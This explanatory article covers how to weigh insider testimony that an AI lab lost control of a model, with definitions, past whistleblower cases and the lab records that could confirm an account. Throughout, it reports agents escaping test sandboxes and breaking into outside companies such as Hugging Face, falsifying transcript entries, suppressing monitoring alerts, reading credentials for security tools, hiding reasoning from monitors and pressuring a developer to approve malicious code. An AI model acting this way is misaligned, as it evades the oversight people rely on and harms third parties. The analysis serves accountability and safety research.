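# Whistleblower testimony as evidence that an AI lab lost control of a model

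## Loss of control, insiders and the evidence they bring

Whistleblower testimony from an AI company is an account of wrongdoing or danger inside the firm, given by someone who works or worked there. Such a person might report that the company lost control of an AI system it was building. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are the most likely to face this. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The systems in question are mostly agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction at each step.

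Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the worry that people could lose control of machines in the early days of computing, and it remained theoretical for decades. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and researchers for the British government all disclosed that models under test had acted outside their test environments, and some of those models had broken into other companies' networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's August 2026 article *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* gathers the disclosures. An insider's story of lost control is now more plausible than it once was, though any particular story may still be false. A forecaster, journalist or official judging such a story first needs to know exactly what the insider is claiming.

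### What counts as losing control

Researchers and governments have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. The strictest in wide use comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026. It defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The report treats such scenarios as hypothetical and distinguishes them from the misbehaviour of present-day systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's wording because it limits the term to catastrophes, which need a different emergency response from lesser failures. No publicly known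 event meets that standard.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is less demanding. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), and the quoted wording does not require the loss to last. In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used a similar definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describing humans as unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

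The loosest definition of loss of control is in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answers in French after its operator has specified English would arguably qualify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research group Apollo Research, compare the bill's definition with others. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has its own legal definitions.

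Whether an event counts as loss of control can depend on the definition used. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Afterwards, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said "significant loss of control events" were already happening, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI slip out of control and destroy humanity?"), applied the Safety Report's definition and judged that one break-in fell far short of it. Both can have the facts right. Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition, people will raise false alarms over minor events and forecasters will misread the early signs of serious ones.

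A definition between the extremes works best for weighing an insider's account. Under this definition, loss of control is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot, for a time, stop or correct it. A witness may have evidence for only one of these two conditions. It helps to sort what the witness describes into one of three grades.

- An agent exceeds its permissions. It does something the developer did not allow, but stays on the machines where the developer put it. A disclosure by OpenAI on 18 November 2026 falls just short even of this: an agent wrote scripts intended to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, and never ran them.
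- An agent escapes its test environment. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a set of machines with little or no connection to the outside, and in an escape the agent's commands take effect beyond it. This need not involve any cunning. Meta told a model to attack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website had the same name, because a contractor had wrongly left internet access open.
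- The developer cannot stop the agent for a time. Staff cut off its access or shut down its machines, and it carries on elsewhere until some further measure works.

Only an agent that the developer cannot stop meets the working definition in full. An agent that runs unnoticed is harder to classify, because staff cannot stop what they do not know about, but nobody has tried to stop it and failed. The UN panel's word "reliably" would probably cover this case, since a developer that misses an escape is not reliably constraining its agents. Someone who requires proof that the agent withstood a shutdown attempt would exclude it. Unless the account includes a failed attempt to stop the agent, the cautious choice is to grade the incident as an escape and note how long the agent ran.

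Other scales rank events by their consequences. Stix and colleagues use severity and persistence to separate "deviation" (some harm, easy to contain) from "bounded" loss of control (great damage, hard to contain) and "strict" loss of control (permanent, up to human extinction). The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* describes five levels, and the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the course of events. Those scales suit a government planning for emergencies. An engineer with a log file can see whether a process kept running after someone ordered it to stop, but will seldom know how much economic damage it did.

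### Why staff may be the only witnesses

A developer runs many of its tests before releasing a model to the public. Staff give an agent a task inside a sandbox, and software logs the agent's commands with the time and the machine. Monitoring programs scan this activity and alert the staff on duty when something looks wrong. The test, the logs and the alerts normally stay on systems that the company controls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI risk is hard to manage partly because developers' information about their products "remains largely proprietary" and commercial considerations make it hard for them to share it.

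Outsiders sometimes see the effects of an escape. OpenAI's staff learned of one only when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But an escape that damages nobody has no victim to report it. A cloud company that rents out the machines would have billing and traffic records, but might not know that the customer was an AI agent. Contractors are more likely to know. The firm Irregular helped run the tests in which Meta's and Anthropic's models got into outside companies, so its employees could also have been witnesses. The term "insider" here therefore includes contractors.

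Insiders could also supply a kind of evidence the published research lacks, such as a worker's account of watching a real agent leave its test environment. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study scored high on external validity, which is confidence that a result from an artificial experiment would hold in real use.

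A worker inside the company may also miss a loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in 2026 that staff did not at first notice when their models broke out. Uuk and colleagues add that the most severe incidents may be undetectable, or that investigators may be unable to trace their cause.

### Four kinds of source

News of a loss of control can reach the public by four routes, and press coverage often blurs them.

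A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, whether inside the company, in government or in the press. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic, testified under his own name to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. According to a report by the news agency AFP, published in the Jamaica Observer as *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), Coxon warned that the leading developers have not worked out how to stop an AI system from chasing goals that nobody gave it. As reported, his warning is about the whole industry, so a forecaster cannot infer from it that a particular agent escaped on a particular day.

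When a journalist reports an unattributed leak, the journalist knows who the source is but the reader does not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they described tests in which keeping the systems under control had become difficult and at times impossible. Readers can't tell whether the sources had separate evidence or had all heard about the same few tests from the same colleagues, which would make their combined testimony weaker. The replies that IBTimes UK quotes from Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirm nor deny any particular event.

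Leaks of this kind are common. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, documents six named whistleblowers and sixteen cases from a single year in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. The two counts are only roughly comparable, because AIWI picked its 22 cases from more than 70, and the named ones span many years and include people from Facebook and Tesla. None of the anonymous cases it summarises concerns an agent that escaped.

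A company's own disclosure draws on the fullest records, but the company decides what to publish and when. OpenAI's statement of 18 November, for example, came a few weeks after the event it described. Companies seldom invent embarrassing failures, so an admission is strong evidence that something happened, but weaker evidence of how bad it was or why it happened.

An outside investigation removes some of that discretion, but usually on the company's terms. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined internal records of the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's permission, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR did not assess whether OpenAI's later fixes worked, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The UK's AI Security Institute avoids part of this problem by running tests itself. It reported that an Anthropic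 model had created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code, but he did not approve it. The public therefore gets evidence from people who do not work for the AI company, but only about the tests that the institute runs.

### Forecasting questions, and what they need from a witness

A forecasting question is about a future event and has written rules for deciding the answer by a set date. Forecasters put a probability on the answer. When the date comes, a resolver applies the rules and declares the answer yes or no. This decision is called the resolution.

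Suppose the question is whether a frontier developer will lose control of an agent for at least an hour before 1 January 2028, and the only evidence that counts is a statement by the developer or a finding by a government body. In December 2027 a former employee tells a newspaper that it happened in June, and the developer declines to comment. The resolver must still answer no, even if they find the employee convincing. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how likely the event is and how likely acceptable evidence is to come out in time if it happens. If the event has a 40 percent probability, and such evidence would come out by the deadline in half of those cases, the forecast should be 20 percent, ignoring the chance that the resolver accepts a false report.

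A whistleblower's account is useful as evidence that a lab lost control of a model to the extent that it is credible, checkable and timely. It is credible if there is good reason to think the witness was in a position to know what happened and is telling the truth. It is checkable if it contains details that someone else could confirm or refute, such as times, machine names or the names of the staff on duty. It is timely if it arrives before the decision that depends on it is made.

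These properties can conflict. Coxon testified under his own name, which helps his credibility, but his warning is too general to check. An anonymous source may speak within days but leave out details that would identify them. That caution is reasonable. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who had access to information leaked to the press.

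### An invented case

The following case is invented. An infrastructure engineer at a frontier AI developer finds logs showing that an agent left its test environment and ran for nine hours on outside machines. The agent hurt nobody, and the company has said nothing about the incident.

The engineer saw the logs first-hand but may have witnessed nothing else. If the logs are genuine and the engineer has read them correctly, the agent did escape, but that doesn't show that the developer was unable to stop it. Staff may have spent nine hours trying, or nobody may have noticed, or someone may have noticed and let the agent run in order to watch it. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as that the outside machines belonged to a contractor and the company had approved the run without telling the engineer's team. Colleagues could probably find out in an afternoon which of these happened.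 An outsider has only the engineer's word, and the company owns the records needed to check it.

The first step in judging this account is to see how earlier ones from AI companies held up. The next is to check the engineer's claims against the records a developer keeps and turn the result into a probability. Colleagues must also have seen something, but they have not spoken. Contracts and dismissals may explain their silence. The strength of that explanation depends partly on the legal protections in California, in a proposed federal bill and in the European Union. How much the silence should count depends on how quickly such news has come out before. The last steps are to write or resolve a forecasting question that accepts the engineer's testimony, and to settle what such testimony can establish.

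## Insider accounts from AI labs so far and how they held up

An insider's account usually contains several claims. The person may have seen one thing, heard another from a colleague, formed a theory about the managers and come to fear what the company will do next. A witness can be right about an event and wrong about its cause, so accepting or rejecting the whole account is often a mistake. The first step is to separate the claims and note the basis for each.

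### Splitting an account into claims

Suppose the engineer in the invented case gives a reporter this statement:

> An agent escaped on Tuesday night and ran for nine hours on machines that aren't ours. The on-call team tried to kill it and couldn't. It was trying to get away from us. Management concealed it, and the next one will be worse.

Some of this is about what happened, some about why, and some about how serious it is. Each claim gets one of four marks.

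- A first-hand fact is something the witness saw happen, or read in the records of the event.
- A second-hand fact is something another person told the witness.
- An interpretation is the witness's explanation or judgement of the facts. Two people can agree on every fact and still differ here.
- A prediction is a claim about something that has not happened yet.

| Claim | What it is about | Mark | What would settle it |
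|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran for nine hours on outside machines | What happened | First-hand fact (the engineer read the logs) | The logs, and the owner of the machines |
| The on-call team tried to stop it and failed | What happened | Second-hand fact, unless the engineer was on call | The team's messages and shutdown commands |
| It was trying to get away | Why | Interpretation | Its instructions and its actions, and perhaps nothing |
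| Management buried it | Why nobody has heard | Interpretation | Who knew, and what they decided |
| The next one will be worse | How serious | Prediction | Nothing yet |

The second row matters most, because the working definition of loss of control requires that staff could not stop the agent. The engineer may also be a poor witness on that point. A reporter will learn more by asking "Were you on call that night, or did someone tell you?" than by asking whether the engineer is sure.

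Words such as "buried", "escaped", "rogue" and "rushed" combine a fact with an interpretation. "Buried", for example, combines a fact (the company announced nothing) with an interpretation (it meant to hide the event). It helps to replace these words with something a log could have recorded, such as "commands from the agent's account ran on a machine outside the sandbox at 02:14".

The marks apply to claims and not to people. Somebody with excellent access to one fact may be guessing about the next.

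### GPT-4 in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. The test took place in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review new models before release, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023).

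Kokotajlo made the claim in The New York Times in June 2024. On 22 August he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, repeated it in a letter to Californian policymakers. They wrote that the deployment had broken internal safety procedures and that they had left because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) ("Their own developers also worry about the new AI models"), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, lists the letter among insider warnings.

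Two of these claims are about specific facts: which model Microsoft ran and whether the board had approved it first. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, not Microsoft, so his claim about the model was probably second-hand, from colleagues. His conclusion that the episode reflected badly on OpenAI was an interpretation.

Microsoft denied the first claim. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Earlier, in 2023, a spokesperson had told Semafor that Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using "earlier models", which left open what it tested there afterwards. Testers had also complained on Microsoft's own forum in November 2022, as Al-Sibai reported in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*.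 Their posts were evidence that Microsoft had given Indian users a chatbot, but the users could not have known which model it used.

Readers in 2024 therefore had a second-hand claim from a former employee of one company and a flat denial from the company that had run the test. Microsoft later confirmed that the former employee was right and that it had tested GPT-4 on its Bing search engine in India. Madhyamam Online reports that the confirmation came after an investigation that The New Yorker published on 7 April 2026. That timing comes from one site's summary of another outlet's work, and Microsoft may have corrected its denial earlier, so the case is weak evidence of how long a false denial lasts.

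Microsoft's confirmation, as reported, covers the model but not the missing approval, and the evidence on approval comes from other people. Drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, The New Yorker's reporters wrote that Microsoft had bypassed the joint board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, said the same when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers had called her, the local news site Piedmont Exedra noted. Campbell and Kokotajlo were colleagues and may have learned of the test from the same people, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence on the point it covers, because Microsoft knew what it had run and had an interest in denying it.

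It is still unclear whether the episode reflects badly on OpenAI. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leadership. Those statements are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from people below the leadership, or before Microsoft had decided to run the test. OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley heard about the deployment only informally, after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. If Altman knew about the deployment, his silence would support Kokotajlo's complaint, but if he did not, much of the blame shifts to Microsoft.

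A company's confident denial is therefore weaker evidence against a narrow factual claim than it sounds. The spokesman may be repeating in good faith what someone told him, and a large company's press office can know less about the facts than a junior researcher does.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test the safety of its most powerful models. The newspaper had eight sources familiar with the testing, including someone who had tested o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Evaluators had six months to test GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times also reported, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into that six-month period, and that OpenAI had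 tested earlier versions of a model than the one it released.

A tester knows first-hand how many days they had for testing and, if the company labelled it correctly, which version they tested. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless". That is an interpretation, and it rests on a prediction that testing will one day miss a dangerous ability.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. In doing so, OpenAI conceded that testing had become shorter but disputed what that meant. AIWI adds that METR, an outside group that tests models for OpenAI, corroborated the report. METR could speak first-hand only about its own access, not that of OpenAI's internal teams.

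The same complaint had surfaced in 2024, when three people told reporters that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure for GPT-4o, the model behind a new version of ChatGPT, to meet a May launch date. They asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to the Sun Journal. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. A spokesman said the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

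Accounts differ on how long GPT-4o's safety testing lasted. Windows Central puts it at under a week, while sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days. One figure may cover a single procedure and the other all of the safety testing, or somebody may have misremembered. The sources agree that the time was short, which is enough for most purposes, but the difference would affect the answer to a forecasting question about whether a developer had tested a model for less than seven days. In a case like this, a number that a witness recalls without a document should be given a margin of a few days.

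### Real transcripts and a doubtful conclusion

A witness who has documents can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told The Washington Post that LaMDA, Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, was sentient. Few people had better access to LaMDA, since Google had Lemoine test whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful speech, and he had talked with it at length.

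In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a long transcript in which the company's language model LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. He disclosed that he had joined several sessions together and edited some of his own questions, but said he had left LaMDA's answers alone. Google did not accuse him of making the conversations up. Its spokesman said a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him the evidence did not support them. Google put him on leave, then dismissed him in July for breaking its rules on confidential information. Most AI researchers who commented agreed with Google in rejecting his claim that LaMDA was sentient.

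The transcripts were weak evidence because Lemoine would probably have obtained similar answers whether or not LaMDA was sentient. A language model learns from text that people wrote, including a great deal about fear and death, and it tends to continue a conversation in the direction the questions suggest. Lemoine's questions assumed that LaMDA wanted people to know it was sentient. It may also be impossible to settle sentience from any transcript, a problem the India claim did not have.

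Someone reporting a loss of control could make the same mistake. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and a log might contain a sentence about avoiding shutdown. A reporter could verify that the agent wrote the sentence, but the claim that it wanted to survive would still be an interpretation. The agent might have written the sentence because its task instructions mentioned shutdown. Commands that the agent ran after staff ordered it to stop are much better evidence because they are directly relevant to the working definition, which does not require a motive.

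### Facts and forecasts in the same testimony

William Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He had been a member of technical staff at OpenAI for three years (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024) and had resigned that February (TechTarget, *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*). His testimony contains at least three kinds of claim.

His most specific claim was about security. He said that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The Decoder quotes the passage in full. This is a factual claim about conditions where he worked, and he probably knew some of it first-hand, though he may have learned from others how many engineers could have done it. He described an opportunity for theft, but did not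 say that anybody had stolen a model or that a model had got out by itself.

Saunders then judged that OpenAI had not made security a priority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). A November 2026 Reuters report, as summarised by Portfolio, gives that judgement some support. It said that OpenAI staff had warned managers about weak internal security before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when Saunders worked there, and that some of them thought the company cared more about keeping up with competitors. The report, as summarised, does not confirm that hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4. Saunders may also have been one of the people who gave the warnings, or have worked with them, in which case the report partly repeats his own account.

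Finally, Saunders thought it "plausible" that a company could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most economically valuable work better than people, in as little as three years. According to The Decoder, he cited the performance of OpenAI's newly released o1 model in mathematics and programming competitions as evidence. The three years end in September 2027, but if no company has built AGI by then, Saunders will not have been wrong, because he said only that it was plausible. To score or use his prediction, a forecaster would need to ask him for a probability.

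The security claim deserves the most weight as testimony because he was describing conditions inside a company that outsiders could not see. His date for AGI was an expert opinion based on mostly public evidence, and any competent outside researcher could offer one too.

### Jacob Coxon's warnings

Jacob Coxon's statements in 2026 are nearly all of the second kind. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). In the version The Korea Times carried, this could happen by the end of the decade.

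His statement includes one factual claim, that his colleagues hold this belief. He would know this first-hand from talking to them, and others at Anthropic have backed him up. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who still worked there, publicly endorsed the warning and put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Portfolio. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who was leaving the company, wrote on 11 September that several former colleagues were terrified of the risks from the systems they were building. So several people do hold the belief, though nobody has published a survey of the whole staff. Their agreement falls far short of confirming that the belief is correct, because they read the same research and see the same test results, and errors in those could mislead all of them.

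Coxon went further at the New York City Council on 5 October, saying that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Read literally, this is too strong, since companies routinely switch AI systems off and retrain them. He explained that developers cannot prevent systems from forming their own goals and lack the safeguards to stop them acting on those goals, The Korea Times reported. Outside scientists can assess this judgement about the state of research from published work, without seeing company logs.

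He predicted that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI "on the current path", and that this could end in extinction, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). If governments or companies slow down, they will have left that path, and nobody will find out whether he was right. The reports of the hearing also give no date for the prediction.

Coxon cited one incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already made public, and he reported no new event. A forecaster who had already counted the break-in should not count it again on the strength of his account.

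The companies' replies were just as vague. Council speaker Julie Menin asked their representatives to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 percent would be equally unacceptable. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that getting AI wrong would have real consequences, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Nobody denied a specific allegation, because Coxon had not made one. Kokotajlo's claim about India, by contrast, was specific enough that Microsoft had to confirm or deny it.

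Several other insiders have spoken out, as Coxon did. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The same week, according to Scripps News, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would encourage the company to manipulate users. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the New York council that the United States was building its own adversary in the form of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of people. None of these warnings describes an agent that staff failed to stop.

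These warnings still carry some information, because people who had access to unreleased models left good jobs over their concerns. An interviewer can follow up by asking, "What did you see that made you think so?" If the answer is a test result or an incident, the interviewer has a new factual claim to mark and check. If it is a general argument about where the technology is heading, the warning should count as one more expert's opinion.

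### What the Initiative counted

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has made the most systematic attempt to collect such accounts. According to *Anonymous Sources*, it tracked 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously, and it classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. AIWI's summaries of those 16 cases include no allegation that a lab lost control of a model. The six named cases it has published include none either. They cover matters such as Facebook's algorithms, Tesla's driver assistance and Microsoft's image generator.

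"AI safety" is a loose label here. The 16 include complaints that a $500 billion data-centre project had stalled, that half of xAI's founding team had left, and that Meta had entered a specially tuned model in public benchmarks. Others are closer to the subject, such as the report on OpenAI's testing and the news that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. AIWI also counts Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal reporting on Sam Altman, which covers the India test again.

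The closest case to an AI system out of control involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began spreading a conspiracy theory about "white genocide", and in July it produced antisemitic posts. Before the May episode, an employee had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. xAI's lawyers blamed the July posts on outdated instructions. By these accounts, people had given Grok bad instructions and could change them, so neither episode meets the working definition of loss of control.

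The strength of the sourcing varies widely. More than 30 current and former workers told Business Insider about requests for child sexual abuse material on Grok, while a single unnamed source described OpenAI's tool for finding leakers. In the best-documented case, someone gave Reuters an internal Meta policy, which AIWI describes as 200 pages long, that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. A company has less room to be vague about a specific document than about employees' general impressions. Meta confirmed that the policy was genuine and revised it.

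AIWI's figures are hard to use as statistics because of how it selected cases. It included only cases about AI safety or frontier AI companies, according to its case-study page, and used only public sources. It asked the whistleblowers to review and endorse the case studies but did not contact the companies to check the accounts. It reports that every named case had an impact on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as impact, and a case that attracted no scrutiny would probably not have made the list.

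AIWI's counts are also slightly inconsistent. It attributes six of the 16 anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, while its own summaries list seven and six. The discrepancy doesn't affect anything important, but anyone quoting the figures should recount the cases.

### What a record this small can support

None of AIWI's 16 cases is about a loss of control, but the cases are not a random sample of insider accounts, so they don't set an upper limit on how common loss-of-control accounts are. Even a random sample of 16 would set only a weak limit. If 17 percent of insider accounts were about a loss of control, a sample that size would contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). Finding none would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the share was below about 17 percent.

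The evidence is weaker still because the tally stops in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its count of zero could mean that insiders kept quiet about escapes before then, or that there were few to report.

Later accounts come closer to describing a loss of control. IBTimes UK reports that sources told Mills, writing for Axios on 24 November 2026, that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources also said that control was at times impossible, which could mean that an agent kept running after staff tried to stop it, or that a model kept ignoring an instruction in a chat window. Portfolio points out that the article contains no comparable measurements showing how control had changed or under what conditions the safeguards failed. Anthropic told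 Axios that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen safety, which is consistent with the sources' worries but doesn't confirm any event. Researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents, may know of something more specific, but the public has no detailed account from them.

No factual claim in the cases above has turned out to be false. Microsoft confirmed Kokotajlo's claim about the model, OpenAI in effect conceded that its testing had become shorter, Meta confirmed the leaked policy, and Google never disputed Lemoine's transcripts. But editors drop stories they cannot verify, and insiders whose claims are discredited early seldom become famous. AIWI's published list omits Lemoine's case, the best-known one in which most experts rejected the central claim. Investigators in other fields handle enough reports to estimate how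 often witnesses are wrong, but there are too few famous AI cases to do the same.

The cases support giving more trust to narrow claims about models, schedules and documents from people who worked close to them, because the claims that held up were of this kind. The judgements built on those facts are mostly still in dispute, and the predictions are untested. Each case also contradicts at least one common assumption, such as that a firm denial settles a matter or that a conclusion is sound if the documents behind it are genuine.

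The hypothetical engineer's claim that the agent ran on outside machines most resembles Kokotajlo's claim about India. Both are about which software ran where, and a company has the records for each. The engineer has the advantage of having read the logs in person, which Kokotajlo probably had not. The engineer's claim that staff could not stop the agent is weaker, and it would stay weak even if the company confirmed the escape.

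## Checking an account against a lab's own records

An agent that runs for nine hours on outside machines leaves records in several places, and most of those records belong to the lab. Someone without access to them can still work out which records should exist, ask the witness about them, and look for copies elsewhere.

### What the witness could have seen

Staff see different parts of an incident. An infrastructure engineer can usually open the machines' logs, a safety researcher reads what the agents wrote as they worked, and security staff on call see the alerts. Perhaps only the lawyers see a letter to an outside victim. The first questions for a witness are therefore which system they had open, whether their job normally gave them access to it, and on what date they looked. If a witness whose job is scheduling chips describes a letter to a victim, the claim is probably second-hand.

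The date of a claimed interaction with a model matters because access to the model can change. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, and told outside reviewers that its own researchers could no longer use it. Anyone who claims to have questioned that model a month later would need to explain how they had access.

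A junior employee's account can be true even if managers knew nothing about the events it describes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that, weeks before the break-in, one of the company's teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident that July did not know about the message board.

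### The records an incident leaves

| Record | What it can prove | Who else may hold a copy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript (instructions, written reasoning and commands) | What the agent's task was and what it attempted | Contractors who ran the test, outside evaluators | The agent may have planted false entries, or a reader may mistake a stray sentence for a motive |
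| Access log (which account reached which machine, and when) | That commands ran on a given machine at a given time | The owner of the outside machine, or its cloud provider | An intruder with administrator rights can alter it, and an account name does not prove who used the account |
| Incident ticket (the file staff open when something goes wrong) | When staff noticed and what they did | A security firm the company hired, a regulator | Anyone can type a fake, and staff may have misunderstood the event |
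| Staff messages | Who knew, and what they thought at the time | Everyone in the conversation | Screenshots are easy to fake, and a joke or guess can read like a fact |
| Notice to an outside victim | That the company believed its agent had reached someone else's system | The victim | A forger can copy a letterhead, and a precautionary notice can look like an admission |

Transcripts are less reliable than their detail suggests. Wijk and colleagues estimated that over 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity. A transcript is good evidence of the instructions an agent received, which normally come from staff, but weaker evidence of what the agent's commands did. The machine that received a command should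 have its own log, which can be used to check the command's effect.

Access logs are most convincing when both sides of a connection kept one. Hugging Face reported the day it cut the agents off, and the reviewers found the same date in OpenAI's transcripts. The two companies kept separate records and had different interests, so the matching dates are good corroboration. Logs from machines that an agent controlled are less reliable, and a copy stored where the agent could not reach it would help check them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A missing alert also proves little. California's lawsuit against OpenAI states that the company reported in October that agents in use there could suppress monitoring alerts, according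 to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

An incident ticket is the best evidence of what staff knew and when, but its title may not mention an escape. OpenAI opened its July incident after agents overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. The security team fixed the server without understanding that the agents had escaped containment. Someone searching the tickets for "rogue" would probably have missed it. Axios reports that two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led on-call staff to the agents' message board, and they decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A ticket recording that decision would show that staff noticed something, but not that they tried to stop the agents and failed.

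Staff messages are the most likely place to find out whether managers hid an event, since tickets seldom record why people said nothing. People also make sensitive decisions by phone, so a lack of incriminating messages does not rule out concealment.

Notices to victims matter most to outsiders because the recipients can share them without risking a job at the AI company. OpenAI told CBS News that it had notified the organisations its models affected (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). But accounts of who told whom can conflict. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company made the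 connection itself and then informed Hugging Face. Both accounts may be roughly right, since Hugging Face had already announced an attack by unknown AI models. The first dated message between the two companies would settle which one informed the other.

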